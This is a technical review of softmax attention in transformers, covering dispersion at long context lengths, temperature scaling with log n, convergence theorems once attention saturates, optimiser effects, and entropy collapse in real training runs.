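NormSoftmax also helped outside these image tasks. It made a sudden drop in the loss come earlier when Hoffmann and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia, and it raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model classifying handwritten characters from a few examples. In a one-layer transformer on a simple reasoning task, it raised the number of successful runs from three to five out of five.

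### Longer contexts need wider gaps

The logit gap required for a given attention weight depends on the number of other tokens in the row. If the other n − 1 logits are equal, a token gets a weight of 1/2 when its logit is log(n − 1) higher than theirs, which is 6.9 at n = 1,000 and 11.5 at n = 100,000. At n = 100,000, a gap of 6.9 gives a weight of only 1 per cent.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that ordinary softmax attention cannot avoid this. If the logits of a row always lie within a range of width δ, the largest possible weight is at most

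e^δ / n,

because the top exponential is at most e^δ times any other. If δ stays fixed as n grows, every weight goes to zero, an effect they call dispersion.

Their theorem shows that δ stays bounded in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, a fixed temperature above zero, continuous layers and attention over the whole context. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors. Continuous feed-forward layers map a bounded set to a bounded set, and an attention head outputs weighted averages of the values, which stay within the region the values span. By induction, queries and keys stay within limits that do not depend on n, and so do their dot products. The theorem does not cover attention restricted to a local window or a temperature that falls as the context grows.

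How soon dispersion sets in depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. At that spread, no token can have more than 7 per cent of the weight. The widest spread in the same model was 14.78, which allows one token to have more than half the weight until the row has more than two million tokens. In Gemma 7B the widest was 32.74, which raises that length to over 100 trillion tokens, so the theorem does not limit the sharpest heads of either model in practice.

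Attention dispersed much sooner in the small models in their experiments. A single head was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. Lowering the temperature of high-entropy rows, without retraining, raised the last two figures to only 57.7 and 14.0 per cent. This is partly because the wrong item sometimes has the highest logit in large sets, and a lower temperature then makes the answer worse.

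Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, connect longer contexts to rank collapse. In a randomly initialised attention matrix, the gap between the largest singular value and the others widens as the context grows. The largest value's direction corresponds roughly to the plain average of all tokens, so the head passes on that average and suppresses the differences between tokens. This can happen within one layer, whereas the collapse that Noci and colleagues describe builds up with depth. *Mind the Gap* proposes removing the dominant component from the attention matrix.

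### The sharp transition at log n

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, calculate how gradients pass through a layer on either side of this limit. In their simplest model, queries, keys and values all equal the normalised token vectors, and every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. An inverse temperature β multiplies the scores, so each token's logit for itself exceeds its logits for the others by

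g = β(1 − ρ).

As n grows, the outcome depends on whether g is below or above log n:

- Below log n, attention becomes uniform. Without residual connections, all tokens collapse to one direction in a single layer, and the average squared singular value of the layer's input-output Jacobian goes to zero.
- Above log n, each token attends only to itself. The layer leaves directions unchanged, and the Jacobian keeps a size that does not depend on n.
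- At log n, each token gives itself half the weight, and the average squared singular value is a quarter of its size above the transition.

This Jacobian describes the gradient that reaches the layers below, not the gradients of W_Q and W_K. When the gap is above log n, the lower layers still receive gradient through the values, but the rows are saturated, so W_Q and W_K stop training. For a row whose competing logits are all equal, J is largest at a gap of log(n − 1), almost exactly where Chen and colleagues find the transition. Keeping such a head trainable therefore requires keeping its gap near log n.

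Chen and colleagues extend the result to tokens whose similarities vary within a range. For these tokens, they prove only an upper bound below the transition. The bound is 4γ²(log n)²/d for tokens of length 1 or more, where γ = β/log n. With γ = 1 and 1,024 tokens, it is about 192/d, which is small for vectors with several thousand components but not for vectors with 64. The theorem therefore guarantees vanishing gradients only in wide models.

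### How fast should the temperature fall?

If the raw gap is fixed, the logit gap can keep up with log n only if the inverse temperature grows like log n. Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rates. Hayase and Karakida derive them all from one rule. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical inverse temperature is then

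Λ = max over t > 0 of log N(t) / t.

The weight of a token at distance t falls as e^(−βt), so Λ is the value of β at which this decay just offsets the growing number of competing tokens. When β is well below Λ, the top token's weight does not separate from the second's, and when β is well above Λ, the entropy goes to zero.

If all rivals lie at the same distance Δ, the rule gives (log n)/Δ. For independent Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, it gives about √(2 ln n)/s, which agrees with Giorlandino and Goldt. The required value grows more slowly in the Gaussian case because the highest of n scores rises with n.

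Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, find that the inverse temperature β must grow much faster when the keys are random points on a sphere. As the context grows, more keys fall close to the query, and the gaps between the best matches shrink. A query can draw on keys within a distance of about 1/√β. On a sphere in d dimensions, that region contains about n·β^(−(d−1)/2) keys, so β must grow like n^(2/(d−1)) to keep the number constant.

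| Scores of the rivals | Growth of the inverse temperature | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | √(log n) | 1.29-fold |
| Fixed distance below the leader | log n | 1.67-fold |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | √n | 10-fold |

The last rate applies only once some keys lie close to the query. In high dimensions, this requires an extremely long context unless the keys vary in only a few directions.

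Existing models use different rates too. Qwen multiplies its logits by a factor that grows like log n beyond the training length, and YaRN's factor grows like (log n)². Hayase and Karakida tested a range of exponents on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The best exponent of log n was about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768, compared with 2.3 and about 1.75 predicted from the attention scores alone. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT with a separate learned temperature for each position up to 1,024. Its best exponents were between 0.35 and 0.46, compared with predictions of 0.52 to 0.69 from the scores.

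At modest extensions, the growth laws give fairly similar temperatures, even though their exponents differ more. At 32,768 tokens, for example, an exponent of 1 multiplies Qwen's logits by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 multiplies them by 1.33.

Hayase and Karakida left out rows with an exact tie for first place, which made up 7 to 9 per cent of rows in Qwen and 3 to 6 per cent in the small GPT. The frequency of these ties makes it more plausible that they explain the growing sensitivity that Mudarisov and colleagues measured in GPT-2.

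### Does scaling with log n help?

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies the logits by s log n, where n is the context length and each head learns its own s. A token with logit z_j then gets a weight proportional to n^(s·z_j). If the largest logit exceeds the others, all equal, by Δ before this scaling, its token's weight approaches 1 as n grows when sΔ > 1, and 0 when sΔ < 1. The method thus makes sharp attention possible at any length, but the head must still learn a large enough s or Δ. Selective Self-Attention's position term also grows with log n.

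Models trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start handled texts beyond their training length better than models trained with standard softmax. Switching already trained models to Scalable-Softmax gave a smaller improvement. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) separately found that Scalable-Softmax improved length generalisation on passkey retrieval with almost every position encoding method tested.

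These results concern texts longer than those seen in training. Earlier, in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) multiplied the logits of a translation model by log n. This helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test lengths matched. During training, a model can adjust W_Q and W_K to widen its gaps to suit the training lengths. None of these tests measured whether log n scaling also strengthens the gradients of those matrices.

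## How fast does training converge once attention saturates?

A saturated row still passes a small gradient, so gradient descent can eventually correct it. For a row with two tokens, the time this takes has an exact formula.

### A row with two tokens

Suppose that one token is right and the other wrong. In this model, g is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's, so it is negative while the wrong token leads. The right token's weight is a = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Let the loss be −a, and let gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, act directly on g:

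dg/dt = a(1 − a) = 1/(2 + e^g + e^(−g)).

Once the right token leads by a large logit gap g, e^g dominates the denominator and dg/dt is about e^(−g). The solution is g ≈ log t, so each further unit of gap takes about e times as long as the one before. The norm of the softmax Jacobian J, 2a(1 − a), shrinks exponentially with the gap, but the gap grows only logarithmically, so the norm falls like 2/t.

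The speed depends on the size of g and not on its sign, so a wrong lead is just as slow to undo. Closing a wrong lead of G takes

2G + e^G − e^(−G)

time units, or about 22,000 for G = 10. The first unit of that distance, from −10 to −9, takes 63 per cent of the time. At a learning rate of η, one time unit corresponds to 1/η steps.

If the loss is −log a instead, the speed is 1 − a, which is close to 1 while the wrong token is far ahead. Closing the lead then takes a time of only G + 1 − e^(−G).

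| Lead of the wrong token | Time to close it, loss −a | Time to close it, loss −log a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 158 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 22,046 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 16.0 |

The logarithm helps because the derivative of −log a, which is −1/a, grows in magnitude as the right token's weight a shrinks and cancels the factor a in a(1 − a). The same happens at the output softmax of a language model, where the loss is −log p_y and p_y is the probability of the correct token y. The gradient at the probabilities is −1/p_y for token y and 0 for the others, so its weighted average is −1. By the formula for Jx, the gradient at the scores is p_y − 1 for the correct token and p_i for every other token i. This gradient no longer contains J as a factor, and it is largest when the model confidently predicts a wrong token.

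An attention softmax has no such cancellation. The loss gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of the output gradient with that token's value, which does not grow as the weight shrinks. This holds even when the model's final loss is cross-entropy. Suppose the right answer's output score exceeds the wrong answer's by c(2a − 1), where c reflects the size of the values. The cross-entropy gradient then multiplies a(1 − a) by at most 2c. For c = 5, closing a logit lead of 10 held by the wrong token still takes about 2,200 time units. The cancellation does occur if the model uses its attention weights directly as output probabilities.

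Once the right token leads, training is equally slow with either loss, taking about 22,000 time units to widen the gap from 0 to 10. The slowness is harmless here because the right token has 99.995 per cent of the weight when the gap reaches 10. A small J is therefore not enough to tell whether a head has finished learning or is stuck.

In a real attention head, the gap depends on a product of query and key weights. The simplest version is g = qk, where q and k are single numbers. Gradient flow on q and k multiplies the gap's growth rate by q² + k², which is 2g when they are equal. Widening the gap from 1 to 10 then takes about 1,250 time units instead of 22,000, but the gap still grows roughly logarithmically in time.

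### The two-phase theorem

Language models usually learn fast at first and then slowly. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the singular values of the weight matrices. They divide each matrix's singular values by their sum and measure δ, the length of the change in the resulting vector over one step. In their runs, δ became small at about the time the loss curve flattened, long before the matrices themselves stopped changing.

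Their theorem covers a transformer with one layer and one head, trained by gradient descent on the full dataset with a constant learning rate and small initial weights. It has three parts:

- After some threshold time, δ stays below a ceiling ε of order η/‖W‖.
- Early in training, each step lowers the loss by at least a constant amount.
- After the threshold, each step lowers the loss by at most a constant times δ^p, and hence ε^p, for some p above 2.

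The ceiling has a simple origin. One step of gradient descent moves a matrix by η‖G‖, where G is its gradient, and this limits the change in its singular values. Dividing by their sum τ gives

δ ≤ (1 + √d) η‖G‖/τ.

If the gradient stays bounded while the weights grow, the relative change must shrink.

The proof of the third part doesn't establish the full claim. For a smooth loss, one step decreases the loss by at most about η times the squared gradient. Zhang and colleagues insert their exponential bounds on the query, key and value gradients, replace the exponentials with powers of 1/τ, and use the fact that 1/τ is proportional to ε. This limits the loss decrease to order ε^p, but δ can be far smaller than ε. For example, a step that only rotates a weight matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so δ is zero, but the step can still lower the loss, which the theorem as stated would rule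 out.

The exponent p has no special meaning either. The proof needs e^(−x) ≤ x^(−p), which holds for every positive x as long as p is at most e (about 2.72). Larger exponents also work with a larger constant. In this argument, the weight norms limit both the spectral change and, if the margins are positive, the loss decrease, so neither has to cause the other.

The theorem assumes positive margins, but the margin for the output scores cannot be positive on natural text. It also assumes that weight norms rise at every step.

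The fast phase has smaller problems. The theorem gives the minimum loss decrease as 3D²η/(2(1 + √d)), where D is a lower limit on the largest of the three products τδ for queries, keys and values. The proof arrives at the same expression without η. Neither constant follows from the preceding inequalities, which give

D²/(2η(1 + √d)²)

when η takes the value chosen in the proof. Since δ is itself proportional to η for small steps, this decrease is also proportional to η. The proof assumes that a positive D exists, so it takes for granted that some early gradient is large. It also requires a smooth loss from the start, but the theorem assumes smoothness only from a later time.

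The threshold time depends on how fast the weights grow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that W_V grows at least linearly and that W_Q and W_K grow faster than exponentially. Their estimate replaces the softmax with its linear approximation around equal logits. This is accurate near their small initial weights, but they extend the growth until the norms cross the threshold, and large norms can produce large logits, for which the approximation fails. The estimate also treats the gradient at the head output as constant, although it falls as the loss falls. If attention saturates, the gradient bounds from the slow phase imply that the gap then grows roughly logarithmically, as in the two-token model.

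The ceiling has another problem. If ε equals a constant times η/‖W‖ at every step, ‖W‖ cancels from the condition the proof uses to guarantee δ < ε. The condition then holds either always or never, so it cannot determine when stability begins. It can determine this only if ε is a fixed number.

### The GPT-2 and LLaMA runs

Zhang and colleagues trained models of four sizes on web text. Their theorem does not cover weight decay that stops the norms from rising, but several of their runs used weight decay.

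| Model | Head dimension | Training tokens | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, long run | 128 | 10.7 billion | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, short runs | 128 | 2.6 billion | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 64 | 2.6 billion | 0.125 |
| LLaMA 0.5B | 64 | 105 billion | 0.1 or 0 |
| LLaMA 2B | 64 | 105 billion | 0.1 |

In GPT-2 Small, δ peaked at about 10⁻² during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4.0. Afterwards δ settled near 10⁻⁴ and the loss fell slowly. The same happened in the other models.

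The feed-forward results make attention saturation a less likely cause. Feed-forward weights do not feed an attention softmax within the same layer, yet their singular values settled at the same time as those of the attention matrices, and their δ was consistently smaller. A cause common to all layers, such as growing weight norms or a falling output gradient, fits these results better.

A second difficulty is that the theorem doesn't explain why lowering the learning rate helps. In the long GPT-2 run, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after 10,200 steps and again after 15,300. Each time, δ dropped at once and the loss began to fall faster. They argue that a lower learning rate helps by lowering the ceiling ε, but also that weight decay helps by raising it. Their theorem supports only the second explanation, because a lower ceiling permits less improvement per step. A likelier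 reason for the first effect is that smaller steps reduce the random error from estimating gradients on batches of text, which the theorem leaves out because it uses the full dataset.

The link from weight norms to the logit gap may also be missing in the GPT-2 runs. QK-norm rescales every query and key to a fixed length, so multiplying W_Q or W_K by a constant no longer changes the logits. Zhang and colleagues took their GPT-2 recipe from a public competition to train a small model quickly. They list three of its features, including squared ReLU activations, but do not mention QK-norm. The runs probably used it anyway, because *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) dates squared ReLU and QK-norm to the same record, set on 14 October 2024, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) also lists them together.

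If QK-norm gives each query and key a length of √d and T = √d, every logit in GPT-2 Small lies between −11.3 and 11.3. Attention can then saturate only if queries and keys change direction. Larger weights still slow training, but the gradient of W_Q falls as 1/‖W_Q‖ instead of exponentially. Doubling W_Q leaves the model's output unchanged, so the same relative change in W_Q requires a step twice as long, and the gradient is half as large.

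The standard LLaMA architecture has no QK-norm, so growing weight norms can widen its logit gaps. If the GPT-2 runs did use QK-norm, both kinds of model slowed down in the same way even though weight norms could enlarge the logits in only one of them. The experiments did not record logit gaps or attention entropies, which would show whether any attention rows were saturated when the loss flattened.

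### What other convergence theorems prove

Several other theorems give convergence rates for models with one attention layer. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) covers binary text classification, and *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) covers next-token prediction. *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of training different weight matrices. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) analyses a multi-head model whose weights stay near their initial values.

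In the table, W is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which some of these models train as a single matrix. t is the number of steps, and c is a positive constant that differs from row to row. The direction error is 1 minus the cosine between W and its limiting direction.

| Theorem | Trained weights | Method | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues | W | Normalised gradient descent | Direction error t^(−3/4), wrong tokens' weights e^(−ct) |
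| Vasudeva and colleagues | W and output vector | The same, with shrinking steps | Loss exp(−ct^(1/3)), direction error 1/log t plus a small constant |
| Huang and colleagues | Values and output first, then W | Normalised gradient descent | Direction error (log t)²/t, excess loss e^(−ct) |
| Song and colleagues | W_V, or all three matrices | Gradient descent | Loss e^(−ct) |
| Song and colleagues | W_Q only, softmax | Gradient descent | Smallest squared gradient so far 1/t |
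| Arda and colleagues | W and later layers | Projected gradient descent | Loss 1/√t plus terms that shrink with more heads |

The limiting direction comes from a max-margin problem. When a head can fit its training data perfectly, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little, so W keeps growing. W* is the smallest-norm matrix that puts the right token at least 1 ahead in every row. Its direction gives the largest possible minimum gap for a given weight norm. Vasudeva and colleagues describe an earlier proof by Tarzanagh and colleagues (2023) that gradient descent can converge to this direction. That proof gave no rate, and with more than one training example it required a suitable initial direction.

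Vasudeva and colleagues removed both limitations for a restricted kind of data. Each text has one best token, all its other tokens are equally bad, and the token vectors are nearly perpendicular. The output vector stays fixed. They also state a rate of t^(−3/4) for the distance between the two directions. The cosine bound alone gives only t^(−3/8), because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cosine).

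Normalised gradient descent, the method in these proofs, divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. In the two-token model, g then moves at a constant speed, and a wrong lead of 10 disappears in 10 time units. After that, the gap grows like t, so J falls like e^(−t), instead of like 1/t as under plain gradient descent. Training is much faster, even though the gradient also vanishes much faster.

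Normalisation divides by the length of the whole gradient, so a saturated row barely moves while other rows still have large gradients. Suppose one row starts with the wrong token ahead by 10, a second starts at a tie, and their gaps can change independently. The second row supplies almost the whole gradient until its own gap is close to 10, and the first row begins to move only then. Both finish after about 19 time units, compared with 22,000 for the first row under plain gradient flow. If the second row could never saturate because its examples had different correct tokens, the first might take far longer to start moving.

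The proved rate is much slower when the output vector is also trained, because of the step size. To control the changing objective, Vasudeva and colleagues let the steps in W shrink like 1/t, so its norm grows only like log t. They also restrict the data more, requiring the best token's vector to be longer than the others and the number of components per token to grow at least as the fourth power of the number of training texts.

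Huang and colleagues obtain a faster rate of convergence in direction under different assumptions. They first train the value and output weights on two-token texts, then hold them fixed and train W from zero. Distinct tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each first token has exactly one possible next token. In longer texts, the last token determines which earlier tokens are useful, and those tokens appear at least as often as any other. One of their examples is a language with four symbols, for subject, verb, object and punctuation, in which a subject at the start is always followed by a verb. Real text breaks the rule that a first token has only one possible next token, for the same reason that it breaks the output margin in the two-phase theorem.

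These theorems do not cover a model whose attention starts out saturated on the wrong tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues require small initial weights because, in their model, the gradient is zero when every best token has an attention weight of exactly 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues start with uniform attention.

Song and colleagues show that the loss can fall exponentially even if W_Q and W_K do not change. Their model predicts numbers with a squared loss, and its output is linear in W_V when the attention weights are fixed, so training W_V alone is an ordinary least-squares problem. For exponential convergence, the attention-weighted averages of the tokens must be linearly independent across the training set. This requires the number of components in each token vector, multiplied by the number of heads, to be at least the total number of training tokens. With 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each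 and 12 heads, each vector would need more than 8,300 components.

Saturated attention can satisfy or violate this condition. If each query attends only to its own token, the averages are the tokens themselves, which can be independent. If every query in a text attends to the first token, the averages are identical and the condition fails. The theorem for all three matrices has the same exponential form but also requires suitable initial weights, such as weights that already give a small loss.

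When W_Q is the only trained matrix, Song and colleagues prove exponential convergence for a Gaussian kernel but not for softmax. The Gaussian kernel computes each attention weight from the distance between query and key and does not make the weights sum to 1. For softmax, they prove only that the gradient approaches zero, and they give an example where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. Amazon Science's *Understanding the training dynamics of transformers* (2024) presents this difference as a possible drawback of softmax.

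That example does not involve saturation. Its two tokens have values that each produce an output of 3, and softmax weights sum to 1, so the output is 3 whatever the weights are. No choice of W_Q can lower the loss, so there is no better solution for gradient descent to find. The Gaussian kernel can produce other outputs because its weights can sum to any number between 0 and 2.

The Gaussian kernel also has small gradients when queries and keys are far apart. The theorem avoids this region by requiring an initial error that shrinks exponentially as the squared size of the query and key weights grows.

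In Song and colleagues' experiments with two-layer models, the Gaussian kernel learned faster than softmax on film reviews and on Pathfinder, a line-tracing task on images. On Pathfinder, the worst final accuracy in ten runs was about 0.62 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.58 with softmax. Both kernels used the same learning rate, so tuning it separately for each might change the comparison. The researchers did not measure whether the softmax rows were saturated.

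Arda and colleagues prove a slower rate but need far fewer heads, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples. The rate does not depend on the length of the text, because the gradient of W contains the covariance of the token vectors under the attention weights, and this covariance is bounded for any length. A smaller J only reduces the covariance. But the method projects the weights back towards their initial values whenever they move too far, so the result does not apply to a head whose logit gap keeps growing.

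### Adam and Muon

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by

η m/(√v + ε₀),

where ε₀ is a small constant. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by the same factor and the step hardly changes. In the two-token model, Adam therefore closes a wrong lead of 10 in roughly 10/η steps instead of 22,000/η. This stops working when the gradients approach ε₀, which was 10⁻⁸ in the LLaMA runs. For the loss −a, the gradient reaches that size at a gap of 18.4.

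Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers while fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Normalised gradient descent trained much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent and almost as fast as Adam. This result supports the idea that step size matters, but the experiment did not isolate the attention matrices or show that any of their rows were saturated.

Adam rescales noise along with the useful part of the gradient. Suppose a parameter's gradient has mean s and standard deviation σ across batches, with σ much larger than s. Each Adam step then moves the parameter in the right direction by about ηs/σ on average, where η is the learning rate. After N steps, this drift adds up to about ηNs/σ, while the random movement is about η√N. The drift exceeds the random movement only after about (σ/s)² steps, or 10,000 if s is 1 per cent of σ.

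If every row is equally saturated, J shrinks s and σ by the same factor, and Adam can restore most of the lost speed. If only some rows are saturated, gradients from the unsaturated rows can keep σ large, because all rows share W_Q and W_K. Adam rescales each parameter's combined gradient, so it can't scale up the saturated row's part alone. At a wrong lead of 10, the factor a(1 − a) is about 0.000045, compared with 0.25 at a tie. If the noise is as large as a tied row's gradient and acts on the same parameters, (σ/s)² is about 30 million.

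Rounding is another source of noise that J does not shrink. The gradient at the leading logit depends on the difference between that token's weight gradient and the row's average, and in a saturated row these two values are almost equal. If the computed average is wrong by 0.1 per cent, the false gradient can be about 20 times the true one at a gap of 10, assuming that the difference between the two tokens' weight gradients is about as large as the gradients themselves. Adam enlarges the false gradient along with the true one.

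Muon averages recent gradients for a whole weight matrix, then replaces the singular values of the average with numbers close to 1 while keeping the singular directions. A weak direction in the gradient of W_Q can thus receive almost as large a step as a strong one. This could help a saturated row if its correction lies in a direction that other rows do not use, but it also enlarges steps in directions that contain only noise.

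Muon is also limited in how much it can enlarge a weak direction. Its standard version divides the matrix by its overall norm and then applies a polynomial five times. Each application multiplies very small singular values by about 3.44, for a total factor of about 485. A direction with a thousandth of the gradient's norm rises to about 0.47, but one with a hundred-thousandth rises only to about 0.005.

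Jordan reports that Muon needs about a third less training data than Adam in the GPT-2 competition. Zhang and colleagues also found that Muon had a lower loss than AdamW, a variant of Adam, throughout their short GPT-2 Small runs. Muon's δ settled near 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻³ for AdamW. Muon learned faster with a smaller spectral change, so δ is a poor measure of speed across optimisers. Neither comparison measured saturated attention rows separately from the rest of the model.

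An optimiser cannot rescale a gradient of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the trailing weight in a two-token row rounds to zero at a gap of roughly 100, and so does J. Weight decay can still reduce the gap because it shrinks W_Q and W_K without going through the loss. At the peak learning rate of the 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA run, 0.0006, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks each matrix by 0.006 per cent per step. Without other updates, the product of their norms halves in about 5,800 steps, which would reduce a wrong token's lead from 20 to 10. In the two-token model with loss −a, the same reduction takes gradient flow about 485 million time units.

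## Do real training runs saturate, and is that why they become unstable?

Early in training, most attention rows become sharper without saturating. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi trained three GPT-2-style models, each with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, on web text for 2,000 updates. Every ten updates, Emadi sampled 512 attention rows from each of three layers: the first, a middle one and the last.

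The mean largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, and normalised entropy fell from 0.987 to 0.726, but most rows stayed almost as sensitive as a row can be. Emadi measured sensitivity by θ, which is highest when a row's weights can be split into two groups with equal totals. For these long rows, Emadi added up the weights from the largest down and used the running total closest to 1/2 to compute a lower bound on θ, called a certificate. The median certificate stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer and at every checkpoint.

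A minority of rows did lose sensitivity. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the certificate fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the random seed. Values this low require one token to have more than half the weight, because if every weight is below 1/2, one of the running totals lies within 1/4 of 1/2 and the certificate is at least 0.75. When a dominant token has weight a, the certificate is θ = 4a(1 − a), so the largest weights in these rows were between 0.82 and 0.93. A row with a largest weight of 0.93 still keeps about a quarter of the maximum sensitivity.

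By the other measure, the spectral norm of J, typical rows became more sensitive. The norm is at most a_max, because subtracting aaᵀ from diag(a) cannot raise the largest eigenvalue, and at least a_max(1 − a_max). It is about 0.01 for a row whose largest weight is 0.010, and 0.14 to 0.17 for one whose largest weight is 0.174. Training was moving these rows out of the flat region, where J is small because the weight is spread over many keys.

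The runs covered 131 million tokens, or 0.17 tokens per parameter, while compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. All the runs used the same model size. The measurements also pooled the rows of all heads in a layer, so with 20 heads per layer, one fully saturated head would supply only about 5 per cent of the sampled rows and leave the median unchanged.

Gradients vanished in Emadi's failed runs while attention stayed almost uniform, so saturation was not the cause. Emadi trained three more models with the older post-norm design, which normalises token vectors after each residual addition instead of before each block. Two of them stalled at a loss of about 7.7, compared with 4.5 for the standard design. Their median largest attention weight was 0.0020, against 0.0019 for perfectly uniform rows. Their gradient norms were at most 7 × 10⁻⁶ in the first 34 layers, compared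 with 0.04 in the last layer.

### Later in training, and heads fixed on one token

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, measured attention much later in training, after 33.6 billion tokens, or 75 per parameter. They trained several copies of a 24-layer model with 450 million parameters, changing only the arithmetic used to compute attention. With 32-bit attention, none of the rows they examined in layer 11 had a weight above 0.999. With FlashAttention-3, which works mostly in bfloat16, 99.4 per cent did.

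They also computed each layer's logit scale, the spread s that unrelated queries and keys would give. In layer 11 it was 7 with 32-bit attention and 51,057 with FlashAttention-3. A spread of 7 can still concentrate a row on a few keys, so the run with 32-bit attention probably had sharp rows too, but those rows were far from one-hot.

Chen, Dong and colleagues compare the saturated layers to attention sinks. In an attention sink, almost every query puts most of its weight on one fixed token, often the first in the text, whatever that token means. This can effectively switch a head off, because if the token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output.

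For a head with 0.999 of its weight on the first token, θ is 0.004 and the norm of J is at most 0.002. The head's W_Q and W_K receive very little gradient, but this does no harm unless another token starts to matter. Saturated heads in a trained model therefore don't necessarily mean that training failed.

### Entropy collapse and divergence

The idea that sharp attention destabilises training comes largely from *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, by Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023). They tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and text. In a well-tuned vision transformer, sharp dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero, which they called entropy collapse, and training diverged.

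They also proved how low entropy can go when a row's logits form a vector of length at most σ. The lowest entropy belongs to a row with one leader and n − 1 equal rivals, with a gap of g = σ√(n/(n − 1)). If a is the leader's weight in that row, then for any row within the limit

H ≥ −log a + g(1 − a), where a = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

The length σ is at most the norm of W_Q W_Kᵀ times a factor for the size of the inputs, so larger weights allow lower entropy. For 1,024 tokens, the maximum entropy is 6.93, and the minimum is 6.4 at σ = 5, 0.49 at σ = 10 and 0.005 at σ = 15.

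However, the bound is loose for ordinary rows. A row of 1,024 random logits with a standard deviation of 1 has a norm of about 32. At that norm, the bound allows an entropy below one billionth, but the row's actual entropy is about 6.4.

Zhai and colleagues propose σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix W by

Ŵ = γW/‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The model can still represent the same functions, but a single parameter now controls the norm of each matrix.

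On the image-classification dataset ImageNet, training with the usual design diverged for seven of eight hyperparameter settings. With σReparam and no layer normalisation before the blocks, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent. In another comparison, σReparam reached 81.9 per cent without learning-rate warm-up or weight decay, against 82.1 per cent for a standard recipe that used both. Fixing the norms instead of learning γ also kept training stable, but accuracy was only 69.8 per cent.

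The translation experiments varied depth. The table gives the number of failed runs out of three. DeepNorm is an earlier method that rescales residual connections and initial weights according to depth.

| Method | 6 + 6 layers | 18 + 18 | 50 + 50 | 100 + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Post-norm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

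In the deeper models, the added stability came with lower test scores. At 50 + 50 layers, DeepNorm alone reached 29.2 BLEU, while DeepNorm with σReparam reached 28.3.

These results show that controlling weight norms can stabilise training. Higher attention entropy may not be the reason, because in the image models σReparam also changed all the other linear layers. The deepest post-norm translation models had vanishing gradients as well as entropy collapse, so their failures have at least two possible causes.

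Zhai and colleagues changed the entropy more directly by cutting the temperature of every attention layer tenfold at a chosen epoch while training a vision transformer for 100 epochs. Cutting it at epoch 10, during warm-up, reduced entropy in the first layer to near zero and made training unstable. When they cut it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy. At epoch 10, reducing the temperature to less than 0.15 of its original value caused instability, but values between 0.16 and 1 did not.

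This intervention is evidence that sudden sharpening can destabilise a model. But cutting the temperature also multiplies the factor 1/T in the query and key gradients by ten, and abruptly changes the output of every layer. The experiment doesn't establish that a gradual fall in entropy would also destabilise a model, and Zhai and colleagues list the causal question as unresolved. Giorlandino and Goldt also intervened, by enlarging the initial query and key weights, and got a similar result.

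Sharpening may also do harm even when training doesn't diverge. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that language models learn worse when attention in the upper layers specialises too early. Lowering the learning rate of W_Q and W_K in those layers delays the sharpening.

### Logit growth at high learning rates

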